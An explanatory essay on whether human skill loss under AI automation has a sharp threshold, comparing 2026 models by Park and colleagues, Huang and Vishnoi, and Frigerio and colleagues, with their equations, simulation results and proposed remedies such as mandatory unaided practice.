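# Is there a sharp threshold in human skill loss under automation?

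## What a threshold in skill loss would look like

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It often follows automation, because people practise a task less once a machine takes it over, and some of them can no longer do it well alone. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had worked with an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Once the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also describes a study of experienced Polish endoscopists who began to use an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth in the intestine. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months after.

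How such losses grow is less clear. They may grow in proportion to their cause, so that a little more reliance on the machine always means a little less skill. Or they may stay small up to some critical point, after which skill collapses. A threshold here is the level of a cause, such as reliance on the machine, past which skill drops abruptly and out of proportion to the change in that cause.

Gradual skill loss and a sharp threshold call for different precautions. If the loss is gradual, a hospital or an airline can test its staff and add practice when scores slip, until they recover. Near a threshold, scores may look healthy until very late, so a limit has to be in place before anyone sees damage. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, draw the same distinction for abrupt change in general, where a sharp change that is hard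 to reverse calls for prevention and a gradual one leaves room to correct course. Some AI researchers already argue for such limits. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, ask how capable AI may become in a given field before measures to preserve human skill should be compulsory. The MIT Stone Center's summary of an economic model of collapsing public knowledge describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Such a cap gives up real benefits, and if the loss is only gradual, regular practice might preserve skill while giving up less.

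A threshold would also matter when automation fails and a person has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator who takes over an industrial process needs manual skill to steady it and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to its new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so automation erodes the skill operators need in an emergency. If skill declined gradually, take-overs would go somewhat worse each year, but after a collapse there might be nobody left who could take over.

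### Performance with the tool and without it

Unaided capability is how well a person or group performs a task once the tool is gone. Delegation is the share of tasks that people hand to the machine, from 0 to 1. AI capability is the machine's performance as a fraction of expert human performance. If experts score 90 on a test and the machine scores 72, its capability on that test is 0.8.

A person's unaided skill can fall while the quality of the finished work rises. Suppose an accountant scores 60 out of 100 alone, the software scores 90, and the accountant gives it half the tasks. The average score is 75. A year later the accountant's own score has fallen to 40, but the software now does nine tasks in ten, so the average has risen to 85. A manager who looks only at the output sees a ten-point improvement and can't tell that the accountant's own score has dropped by a third. *Cognitive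 Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* describes this kind of atrophy as a loss of resilience.

In that 2026 paper's model, people keep performing acceptably under routine conditions while they become less able to handle disruption, harder problems or an unfamiliar field.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already had, so it also differs from never having learned one. Lenharo reports a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers learned less from the task, but they did not lose an ability they already had, as the endoscopists did when their rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

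### Four shapes of loss

The invented numbers below show four ways in which skill might depend on the share of working hours a worker spends with a tool switched on. Each number is the worker's score out of 100 without the tool, once the worker has kept to that share long enough for the score to settle. The jump has two columns because its score also depends on whether tool time has been rising or falling.

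| Share of hours with the tool | Steady decline | Steep but continuous fall | Kink | Jump (tool time rising) | Jump (tool time falling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 99 | 96 | 94 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 60 | 94 | 91 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 21 | 74 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 20 | 54 | 15 | 15 |

In the steady decline, the score drops five points for every extra tenth of tool time, wherever the worker starts. In the steep fall, the worker loses almost no skill at first and then loses most of it between 0.5 and 0.7. The steep fall is still continuous, with a score of 64 at 0.59, 60 at 0.60 and 56 at 0.61. A worker who cut back from 0.61 to 0.59 would regain the lost points along the same curve.

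A kink is a change of slope. For example, skill might fall by one point for each 0.1 increase in automation up to 0.6, and by ten points for each 0.1 beyond that. The critical value of 0.6 might be a sensible place for a warning, but skill doesn't collapse there, since going from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers it by only one point.

In this example of a jump, a worker whose tool time is 0.70 keeps a score of about 90, but at 0.71 the score falls to about 20 and cannot settle anywhere in between. Cutting tool time back to 0.70 does not restore the skill, which returns only when tool time falls below 0.3.

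Only the jump is strictly a threshold, but researchers who take widely spaced measurements could easily confuse it with the steep fall. If they measure skill only at 0.4 and 0.8 as tool time rises, they will find a loss of more than 75 points in both cases.

"Abrupt" here means that a small change in the driver produces a large change in skill, even if that change takes a long time. Abrams and colleagues give the example of ice sheets, which may take millennia to collapse after they pass a tipping point. A worker pushed just past 0.70 might likewise take years to sink from 90 to 20, losing a little each month. A smooth loss over months without practice also does not rule out a jump as tool time increases. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) presents a model in which unused skill fades smoothly but there is still a jump.

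### Feedback and two stable states

Feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change of the same kind, turns smooth fading into a jump. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of leaning back on a chair. If you lean a little, your weight brings you upright again, but past a certain angle each further degree of tilt strengthens the pull that is tilting you, and you end up on the floor. Upright and on the floor are both stable, and having two stable outcomes under the same conditions is called bistability. At the balance point between them, called the basin boundary, a nudge either way decides the outcome, because every position on one side leads back to upright and every position on the other leads to the floor.

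Each coat hung on the back of the same chair, now empty, moves its balance point closer to upright, so a lighter knock will topple it. With the fifth coat, the chair falls without a knock. Taking that coat off does not raise the chair, even though it stood with four. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing the change that caused a collapse does not undo the collapse. Recovery requires reversing the cause further, and for the chair even removing every coat is not enough, so somebody has to lift it.

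People's skill affects how much they delegate, which in turn affects their skill. People who are good at a task have less reason to hand it over, so they keep practising and stay good. People who have become rusty see the machine do better, so they hand over more and get rustier. Skill and dependence can therefore both be stable states with the same tool. If the boundary between these states is a skill score of 55, a worker who starts at 60 recovers, while one who starts at 50 keeps losing skill.

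Feedback by itself is not enough; it has to be strong. Abrams and colleagues express its strength as a gain *g*, the factor by which a change grows on each trip around the loop:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Suppose a worker loses eight points of skill. With a gain of 0.5, the extra delegation that follows removes another four points, then two, then one, and the total loss levels off near 16 points. With a gain of 1.2, the later losses are 9.6 points, then 11.5, then 13.8, and skill keeps falling until little is left.

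*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single learner who delegates some tasks to an AI. As long as the share of delegated tasks stays fixed, the learner's skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. Two stable outcomes appear once the learner adjusts that share according to whether the AI or the learner's own work performs better. A rule that fixes how much people delegate could therefore remove the jump between outcomes, though not the ordinary loss from reduced practice.

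### Which variable, and for whom

A claimed threshold for skill loss needs to specify the variable it applies to. Park and colleagues' threshold of 0.85 is a level of AI capability. Krakauer's threshold is a level of tool availability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it depends on training: about 0.38 for someone who never learned the task and 0.87 for someone well trained. Because 0.85 and 0.87 measure different things, their closeness is not evidence for either threshold. Huang and Vishnoi's boundary separates combinations of starting skill and starting delegation. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, another 2026 paper, is about adoption.

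In that paper's model, the quality of AI-assisted work starts to decline once the number of people using AI passes a critical level, because errors spread while people get worse at evaluating the results.

The right remedy depends on which variable has the threshold. A threshold in AI capability would be a reason to restrict the tool or add safeguards as it improves. If the threshold is in how much work people delegate, a quota of unaided work would address it directly. If it is in starting skill, people should learn the task before they get the tool. A threshold in the share of people using AI would be a reason to keep some of the workforce practising without it.

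A threshold in one variable can also move when other variables change. Abrams and colleagues give the example of the Amazon rainforest, which may survive the loss of half its trees under some conditions of climate and fire but collapse after losing a fifth under others. They conclude that a threshold is usually a surface running through several variables. A single critical number is therefore valid only for the values the other variables had when it was calculated.

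A threshold claim also has to specify whether it is about a person, a workforce or a society, since skill can decline differently in each. Suppose a hundred workers each lose their skill abruptly, the first when tool time reaches 1%, the second at 2%, and so on. Their average skill would fall in a nearly straight line as tool time rises, so a study of averages would find no threshold even though every worker had crossed one.

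Average skill in a population can also change abruptly when each person's skill rises or fades smoothly. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model where people copy the working habits of those who do better. In the simplest version, where everyone has the average skill, AI adoption jumps when its benefit reaches 0.925, on a scale where fully skilled unaided work earns 1, and average skill drops. Adoption falls back, and skill recovers, only when the benefit drops to 0.325. When the model tracks individuals separately, the two thresholds are closer together, at about 0.96 and 0.79, because those who still work unaided remain better than the average. The same average can also describe very different populations. With 40% of people using AI, average skill is 0.60 both in a population where nearly everyone is close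 to 0.60 and in one split between experts and people with almost no skill left.

In a whole society, shared knowledge may collapse rather than anyone's skill at a particular task. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the general knowledge that a community builds up as a by-product of its members' efforts to learn. In the model, this knowledge can vanish once the advice of AI agents passes a certain accuracy, if people cut back their own learning strongly enough in response. Individuals may still be getting excellent advice while this happens. The result is relevant to deskilling, but the accuracy threshold is not the point at which a doctor or a pilot forgets how to work.

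### Three positions

Park and colleagues claim that people's unaided capability collapses once AI capability passes a single critical value, K*, at about 0.85 of expert performance. They allow that the exact value may vary somewhat with conditions.

Krakauer, Huang and Vishnoi, and Frigerio and colleagues argue that tipping points exist but vary with the person and the setting, including prior skill, delegation habits and what other people do.

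The view that skill declines gradually, with no critical point, draws mainly on research into skill retention. For example, in a meta-analysis of 53 studies, summarised by Krakauer, skill loss grew from almost none just after training to a large amount after a year without practice.

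## The case for one critical value of AI capability

Park and colleagues, three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, published their argument in March 2026. Researchers had written about the ironies of automation for decades and had measured skill loss in several professions. In the engineers' view, nobody had combined these findings into a model that could predict when the loss becomes catastrophic.

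Park and colleagues' model is inspired by the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside aphids and relies on them for functions it once performed itself. Its genome has shrunk from about 4,300 genes to 580, and the lost genes do not come back. Park and colleagues argue that people who hand mental work to AI are in a similar position, because they stop maintaining abilities that the AI supplies.

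Park and colleagues build a mathematical model from three statements about learning that they consider uncontroversial. The model does not assume a sharp threshold, but they find that human capability collapses in it once AI is good enough.

### Three axioms and two equations

The axioms are that learning requires existing capability, that it requires practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. To support the first, the paper points out that nobody learns calculus without algebra, or advanced surgery without basic surgical skills. For the second, it cites findings from neuroscience that learning movements takes repetition and learning knowledge takes effortful recall. Its evidence for the third includes the decay of flying skills and the shrinking of the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, in people who rely on GPS.

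One equation combines all three axioms:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is a person's unaided capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is delegation. The left-hand side is the rate at which capability changes.

The first term is learning, and α is the learning rate. The factor (1 − D) is the share of tasks the person still does, so somebody who delegates everything learns nothing. The factor (1 − H) slows learning near mastery, where little is left to gain.

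The factor (H + ε) expresses the axiom that existing skill helps people acquire more. Without ε, a person with no capability could never acquire any. Park and colleagues set it to 0.01 to represent education and training, which let even a complete beginner learn slowly. With their baseline learning rate of 0.05 and no delegation, capability grows by about 0.0128 per time step when H is 0.5, but by only 0.0005 when H is 0. In Krakauer's model, by contrast, complete beginners learn fastest.

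The term βHD represents forgetting, which is proportional to the person's current capability, H, and to how much they delegate, D. Suppose a worker has a capability of 0.8 and the forgetting rate, β, is at its baseline value of 0.03. If the worker delegates 10% of tasks, learning adds 0.0073 per step and forgetting removes 0.0024, so skill improves. Learning and forgetting cancel out when the worker delegates about 25%. At 60%, learning adds 0.0032 and forgetting removes 0.0144, so skill declines.

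Delegation changes too, according to another equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is AI capability. The term with γ represents "rational adoption", in which people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. γ sets how strongly they react. The term with δ represents social pressure, in which people delegate more when the population's average delegation, D̄, is higher. Both terms contain D(1 − D), which makes delegation change slowly when it is close to 0 or 1 and faster in between, as in standard models of how new products spread.

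In this equation, social pressure can only increase delegation. If γ and δ are at their baseline values of 0.5 and everyone is alike, delegation falls only when people's capability exceeds the AI's by more than the share of work they delegate. Someone with a capability of 0.95 who delegates a tenth of their work to an AI at 0.90 is ahead by only 0.05, so they will delegate more even though the AI is worse at the job.

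### The loop and the two stable states

Together, the equations produce a loop in which delegation erodes skill and lost skill leads to more delegation. Better AI strengthens this loop by widening the gap between K and H.

The loop can end in two states. In the autonomous state, people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). Dependence is stable at every level of AI capability, and autonomy is stable as long as K is below 1. If people have no skill and delegate nothing, both their skill and their delegation begin to grow, so the loop does not end there.

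A balance point called a saddle lies on the basin boundary between autonomy and dependence. With the baseline rates, the saddle is at a human capability of 0.77 and a delegation of 0.27 when K is 0.5. It moves to 0.94 and 0.09 when K is 0.85, and to 0.98 and 0.03 when K is 0.95. As AI improves, the saddle gets closer to the autonomous state, so a smaller drop in skill or rise in delegation is enough to tip people into dependence. At K = 1 the saddle merges with the autonomous state, and only dependence remains stable.

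The three axioms cover only the capability equation, which does not produce two stable states by itself, although Park and colleagues say that the two states emerge from the axioms. If a rule held delegation constant, capability at the baseline rates would settle at about 0.80 with a quarter of tasks delegated, 0.41 with half and 0.01 with three quarters, wherever it started. The loss would be severe, but it would grow gradually with delegation. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the jump appears only when people adjust how much they delegate.

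The case for a threshold therefore depends heavily on the delegation equation, which is a claim about behaviour. Park and colleagues offer some evidence for it. Programmers at first accepted 30% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and 34% six months later, and those with less experience accepted more. In another study, 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect diagnoses from an AI. These findings suggest that people come to rely on AI, and that less skilled people rely on it more. They do not establish the model's prediction that people who cross the boundary keep handing over work until none is left.

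### The simulated collapse

Park and colleagues simulated 100 agents to find out where capability collapses. Each agent has a capability, which starts at about 0.8, and a delegation, which is its probability of using the AI at each step and starts at about 0.1. An agent's capability falls a little when it uses the AI and rises a little when it works unaided. Every agent then adjusts its delegation in response to the AI's lead and the average delegation of the other agents. Both capability and delegation also undergo small random changes, and in 5% of steps the AI fails and all agents work without it.

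A run lasts 200 steps, and its result is the average capability over the last 20. The study covers 50 values of K between 0.50 and 0.99, with 50 runs at each, for a total of 2,500.

| AI capability (K) | Average unaided capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

An improvement in AI capability from 0.85 to 0.90 removes almost three quarters of the capability that people still had. Park and colleagues define K* as the point where the curve is steepest, and place it at about 0.85. At that point, a rise of 0.01 in AI capability lowers human capability by about 0.12. Because the curve averages over agents and runs, it shows a steep slope rather than a sudden drop, even if individual agents lose capability abruptly.

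They call the result the enrichment paradox, after an effect that the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig described in 1971. A richer food supply for a prey species can upset the balance between the prey and its predators and may drive them to extinction. In their analogy, human capability is the prey, delegation is the predator and better AI is the richer food supply. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because predator and prey numbers swing up and down, while capability in their model collapses and stays low.

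The collapse comes before K reaches 1, even though the autonomous state is stable up to that point in the equations alone. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random fluctuations, which carry some agents across the basin boundary early. Each agent that crosses raises the average delegation, which increases the pressure on the rest.

Differences among the agents have the opposite effect. The equations treat all agents as identical and predict 46% to 152% more capability loss than the simulation, in which some agents delegate little and stay skilled.

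Park and colleagues also changed the model's settings one at a time to see how far K* would move. In the table below, scope is the share of mental tasks in professional work that the AI can do. The baseline is 0.7, their estimate for current systems.

| Setting | Values tried | Resulting K* |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate (β) | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.825 to 0.915 |
| Learning rate (α) | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.865 to 0.915 |
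| Social pressure (δ) | 0 to 2.0 | 0.845 to 0.895 |
| Scope | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.865 to 0.925 |
| Response to the AI's lead (γ) | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.875 to 0.905 |

The paper's best argument for a single critical value, K*, is that its estimates vary so little. A tenfold difference in the forgetting rate moves K* by only 0.09, and all the results lie between about 0.82 and 0.92. The paper concludes that any system combining this kind of learning with forgetting through disuse will have a threshold. If this is right, policymakers could know roughly where the danger begins without knowing exactly how fast a skill fades.

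The table gives weaker support than it seems to. Park and colleagues computed these ranges in an earlier set of runs with different baseline values, and three of the five lie entirely above 0.85. They also changed only one setting at a time, so the table doesn't show how far K* would move if forgetting, social pressure and scope all differed at once, as they might between two professions. They expect a higher K* where skills fade more slowly than in the range they tested, as in aviation.

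They also keep K constant within each run, although real AI systems improve. They expect that a rising K would probably bring dependence sooner.

### Outages and compulsory practice

Leading AI models have been above 0.85 since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, according to the paper's averages of benchmark scores. Most of the paper's practical advice is therefore about preserving skill when AI is already past the threshold, and the paper tests this advice at K = 0.9.

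One experiment varies how often the AI fails. With an AI that never fails, average human capability ends at 0.127. It rises to 0.160 when the AI is unavailable in 5% of steps, 0.208 at 12%, 0.278 at 20% and 0.346 at 25%. Outages force people to do the work themselves, which maintains their skill. Park and colleagues call this 2.7-fold improvement antifragility, Nassim Taleb's term for benefiting from disorder.

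The simulation also replaces 2% of the agents at each step with newcomers, who start with the population's average capability. As that average falls, each new generation starts lower. When all newcomers started with a capability of 0.5 instead, the population still became dependent, but more slowly.

Outages helped in all 20 combinations of forgetting rate and scope that Park and colleagues tried, and they helped most where dependence was worst. Outages in a fifth of steps made human capability 1.2 times as high as without them when forgetting was slow and the scope narrow, and 11 times as high when forgetting was fast and the scope broad. The exact size of the main result is less certain, since a comparison in the paper's supplement puts the improvement at 2.3-fold in the simulation and 2.7-fold in the equations.

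Even the best of these outcomes, a capability of 0.346, is less than half of what the agents had at the start and barely above 0.3, the paper's cutoff for collapse. At K = 0.9, frequent outages slow the loss considerably but don't prevent it.

Requiring people to do some of their tasks without AI is a more deliberate way to force practice. Park and colleagues also simulated this, again at K = 0.9.

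| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Average unaided capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The starting value is 0.159 rather than 0.127 because the AI in these runs already fails in 5% of steps. A 20% rule corresponds to one day without AI in a five-day week, and the paper estimates that about a fifth of that day's productivity would be lost. It argues that this loss is small if the alternative is permanent dependence. As a precedent, the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low.

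In the simulation, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks unaided leaves them with 92% more capability than having no rule, but their capability still falls from about 0.8 to 0.305. Park and colleagues write in their introduction that a 20% rule preserves the majority of human capability, which their figures contradict. Capability passes 0.5, which they treat as the minimum for resilience, only when people do 40% of their tasks unaided.

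Each additional 10% of required practice adds more to capability than the last, up to 30%. The first 10% adds 0.059, the second 0.087 and the third 0.113, while the fourth adds slightly less, 0.110. In this model, a small requirement would therefore preserve little skill, and an employer who wanted to preserve more would have to give up a substantial share of the AI's help.

In Park and colleagues' model, a perfectly reliable AI leaves people the least able to cope without it. They see a broader lesson here for engineers, who normally try to make systems as reliable as possible. They recommend that organisations plan regular drills, like fire drills, in which staff work as if the AI had failed, and they cite armed forces, which train with degraded equipment.

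### Why calculators are safe

Calculators are a problem for the idea of a critical value. They do arithmetic better than almost anyone, so their capability is close to 1, yet they have not made people helpless.

Park and colleagues answer that a calculator replaces very little. They estimate its scope at 0.01, because arithmetic makes up less than 1% of the mental tasks in daily life, and they estimate the scope of AI in 2030 at 0.80. A tool that excels at one narrow task leaves most abilities in regular use. People also feel little social pressure to use a calculator, whereas workplaces and schools increasingly expect them to use AI.

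The paper applies the same reasoning to history. It gives the machines of the Industrial Revolution a scope of 0.05, because early machines took over only specific manual tasks such as spinning and weaving. It gives the Roman slave economy a scope of 0.60, because enslaved people did much of the farming, administration, teaching and accounting, and it presents the effect on the capabilities of Roman society as catastrophic. The paper describes these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates that show only roughly where each case belongs.

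The calculator example makes Park and colleagues' claim narrower than "AI becomes dangerous at 0.85". That threshold applies to an AI that can do about 70% of professional mental work, in a society with moderate pressure to use it. They say that capability multiplied by scope is what matters, but their sensitivity results do not fit such a simple rule. When scope triples from 0.3 to 0.9, K* falls only from 0.925 to 0.865, so the product at the threshold rises from about 0.28 to 0.78 instead of staying constant. Scope also appears in neither of the two equations. Their explanation is plausible, but a regulator could not use the equations to work out how narrow a tool must be to be safe.

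### What people do with the time they save

An accountant who leaves the bookkeeping to software may spend the time advising clients and become more capable overall. Park and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against their view. To test it, they extended the model to two independent skills that compete for the same limited time.

If the AI takes over one skill and people do nothing with the time they save, that skill collapses and the other stays the same. If they spend all of that time on the other skill, their average capability ends slightly higher than it would have been without AI, so the objection is correct in this case, even though one skill is gone. But if the AI becomes good at both, both skills collapse, however people divide their time.

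So moving to other work helps only while AI is strong at one skill and weak at the other. Park and colleagues expect this period to end as AI becomes more broadly capable, so they see new work as temporary protection. Their conclusion depends on AI catching up in whatever people turn to next. Their model has only two skills, so it cannot test whether people would keep finding new skills quickly enough to stay ahead. They name a version with many skills as a priority for future work.

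### A hypothesis, by the authors' own account

By early December 2026 the paper seemed to have no revised or journal version and little published response, though Frigerio and colleagues cite it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) later took up a similar question, modeling two broad abilities: reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. This model too can have a tipping point as AI capability rises, but that depends on how much AI interferes with the way reasoning builds knowledge. With moderate interference, both abilities decline smoothly, in one case by about 9% and 14%. The tipping point appears when the interference is stronger. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

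Park and colleagues are similarly careful about K*. They fitted forgetting rates to studies from four fields and compared the model with two decades of school test scores. They say current evidence supports the rates at which skills decay, but not two stable states or a critical threshold. Those follow from the form of the equations, and nobody has observed them directly. They name two testable predictions: unaided capability should drop abruptly as AI performance rises, and people who have lost a skill should fail to regain it when they stop using the AI. Until long-term studies have checked both, they write, K* is "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

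## The case for tipping points that vary with person and setting

Several other models from 2026 also contain tipping points, but no single threshold value applies in every case, and under some conditions there is no tipping point. Huang and Vishnoi model one learner, Frigerio and colleagues model a population whose members copy one another, and Acemoglu and colleagues model the knowledge a community shares.

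### One learner with a fixed share of AI work

Huang and Vishnoi's learner faces a long run of similar tasks, such as weekly maths problems, and hands a share *p* of them to an AI. The learner's skill is θ and the AI's is θa, both on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance. Skill changes according to this equation:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the learner does alone and with the room left for improvement. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, and Δ measures how quickly disuse erodes skill compared with how quickly practice builds it. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for its mathematical properties and do not claim that human learning follows this exact form.

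Suppose a school fixes the share of problems that students may give to the AI. Skill then settles where learning and forgetting cancel:

long-run skill = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, long-run skill is 0.67 if students delegate a fifth of the problems, 0.33 if they delegate half and 0.11 if they delegate four fifths, whatever their skill at the start.

This curve has no threshold and is steepest at the beginning. The first fifth of delegation reduces skill by 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the last fifth. If a school waited for a sudden collapse before acting, its students would already have lost most of their skill.

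### A learner who decides how much to delegate

Outside a classroom, few people delegate a fixed share. In the full model, the learner compares results and leans towards whichever does better, their own work or the AI's:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

The squared terms are the losses from imperfect work. An AI at 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. A learner with a skill of 0.6 has a larger loss, 0.16, and so delegates more, while a learner at 0.9 has a smaller loss, 0.01, and delegates less. κ sets how quickly the learner responds.

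This one change produces the same two stable outcomes as Park and colleagues' model, either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation. "No skill" is a simplification, because in the general version of the model skill falls to a default level, which Huang and Vishnoi set to zero for most of their analysis.

The saddle, the balance point on the boundary between the two outcomes, has to meet two conditions. Delegation stays constant only if the learner is exactly as good as the AI, so θ = θa. Skill stays constant only if learning and forgetting cancel at that level, which requires a delegation of

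p = (1 − θa)/(1 − θa + Δθa)

With Δ = 2, the saddle is at a delegation of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33, for an AI at 0.5. For an AI at 0.8, it is at 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6), or 0.11. The saddle is lower for the better AI because keeping up with it takes more skill and therefore more practice, which leaves less room for delegation.

The rest of the boundary is a curve through the saddle. It rises with skill, so a skilled learner can usually delegate more than a beginner without tipping. Even modest delegation can make a beginner dependent. Experts can tip too, because at any skill short of perfect, some level of delegation is too much.

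A learner with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a fifth (0.2) of their tasks may reach full skill or become dependent, depending on how good the AI is. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the boundary for this learner is at least 0.33, so delegating a fifth is safe and the learner progresses towards full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the boundary is 0.11. The learner is as good as the AI at first but practises too little to stay there. Once their skill falls below 0.8, the AI does better than they do, so they delegate more and end up dependent.

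### A critical capability for each learner

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI never raises the boundary, and that the boundary passes through every possible combination of skill and delegation as AI capability goes from 0 to 1. Each learner therefore has a critical AI capability, but it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A value such as K* could apply to everyone only if all learners started alike and forgot at the same rate.

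In the equations, students who have settled at a skill of 0.67 under a rule that lets them delegate a fifth of their work have a critical AI capability of 0.67. If the school drops the rule, they recover full skill when the AI is below that value and become dependent when it is above. For students who have settled at 0.33 after delegating half their work, the critical capability is 0.33. An AI with a capability of 0.5 would therefore leave the first group skilled and the second dependent.

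The tipping point also depends on the type of skill, through Δ. The table shows how much a learner who is exactly as good as the AI can delegate before tipping.

| AI capability | Slow forgetting (Δ = 1) | Medium (Δ = 2) | Fast (Δ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The amount a person can safely delegate shrinks steadily as AI improves, with no sharp change at any particular capability. Someone whose skill fades slowly can delegate as much to an AI with a capability of 0.8 as someone whose skill fades quickly can delegate to one at 0.5.

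In one variant, learners respond to how good they think the AI is, so the boundary also depends on their beliefs. A learner who rates an AI at 0.8 when it is actually at 0.5 faces the same boundary as if it were at 0.8. Overrating a mediocre tool can therefore be as dangerous as using an excellent one.

An AI's average score can also overstate how much it attracts learners. Suppose an AI is perfect on half the tasks and scores 0.4 on the others, for an average of 0.7. The model squares losses, so large mistakes count heavily, and this AI attracts learners only as much as one that scores about 0.58 on every task.

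### Early gains that hide the loss

Using an AI at first improves the work of a learner who starts out less skilled than it is. For example, if the learner's skill is 0.4, the AI's is 0.5 and delegation is 0.3, the learner's average loss is about 0.33, compared with 0.36 for working alone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage always ends, at the latest when the same learner, practising without AI, would have caught up with the AI.

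Learners take much longer to catch up with a better AI. Under the model's equation for unaided practice, a learner who starts at 0.4 needs about 0.7 units of time to match an AI at 0.5, 5.1 units to match one at 0.8 and 21.7 to match one at 0.95. A better AI can therefore keep results looking good for longer and also make eventual dependence more likely. Even learners who end up fully skilled get there later than they would have without the AI.

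The two outcomes also appear in variants with several skills, a different measure of loss, or an AI that improves over time. Huang and Vishnoi proved their main results only for the basic model, and several of the variants rest on simulations. They took none of the parameters from data on real learners, and they present the model as a description of possible patterns of behaviour. Figures such as 0.33 and 0.11 therefore illustrate how a boundary would move rather than estimate where it is for any real skill.

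### A population that copies success

People also learn from others whether AI is worth using. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, each person either works unaided or uses AI. An unaided worker earns *b_h* times their skill. An AI user earns a benefit *b_a* minus a crowding cost:

AI user's payoff = b_a − cx

*x* is the share of people who use AI, and *c* is the strength of crowding. Crowding reduces the benefit of using AI because AI-assisted work tends to look alike. A designer may stand out by using AI when few others use it, but not when everyone's designs look similar.

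Skill rises towards 1 while a person works unaided. While they use AI, it falls towards η, the level they would keep if they always used AI. Each person occasionally compares their earnings with a randomly chosen person's and tends to copy that person's way of working if it pays better. A few people also switch at random, at a rate *m*.

Suppose *b_h* is 1, *b_a* is 0.6, *c* is 0.25 and η is 0. When everyone is fully skilled and works unaided, each worker earns 1. The first person to adopt AI earns only about 0.6 and so has a reason to switch back. When everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, each worker earns 0.35, and anyone who tries to work unaided earns almost nothing. Both ways of working therefore sustain themselves with the same technology and payoffs.

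For two stable outcomes to be possible, the model requires

b_h(1 − η) − c > 8m

The first term, *b_h*(1 − η), is how much the value of unaided work falls through skill loss as the population goes from no AI use to universal use. The crowding cost *c* is how much the value of AI-assisted work falls over the same range. If skill loss has the larger effect, each new user makes AI relatively more attractive to the rest, which encourages further adoption.

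The 8*m* comes from random switching, which pulls the population towards an even split between the two ways of working. Feedback has to overcome a pull of at least 8*m*, the minimum of *m*(1/*x*² + 1/(1 − *x*)²), which occurs at *x* = 0.5. In the baseline, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.75 and 8*m* is 0.016, so the population easily meets it.

Meeting this condition makes tipping possible for only some values of the AI benefit. Without random switching, the baseline has two stable outcomes when the benefit is between 0.25 and 1. A little switching narrows the range to about 0.33 to 0.92. If there were no crowding or random switching and AI users kept no skill, the range would run from 0 to 1. This matches Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which two outcomes exist for every AI capability strictly between 0 and 1.

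If crowding has the larger effect, the population settles into a mix of people who use AI and people who work unaided. With a crowding cost of 1.2 and a benefit of 1.1, for example, half use AI. When more than half use it, AI-assisted work loses so much value that some users go back to working unaided.

### Why individual skill narrows the range

The range of 0.33 to 0.92 applies when everyone in the model has the average skill. It narrows when the model tracks each person's skill separately, because people who still work unaided stay in practice.

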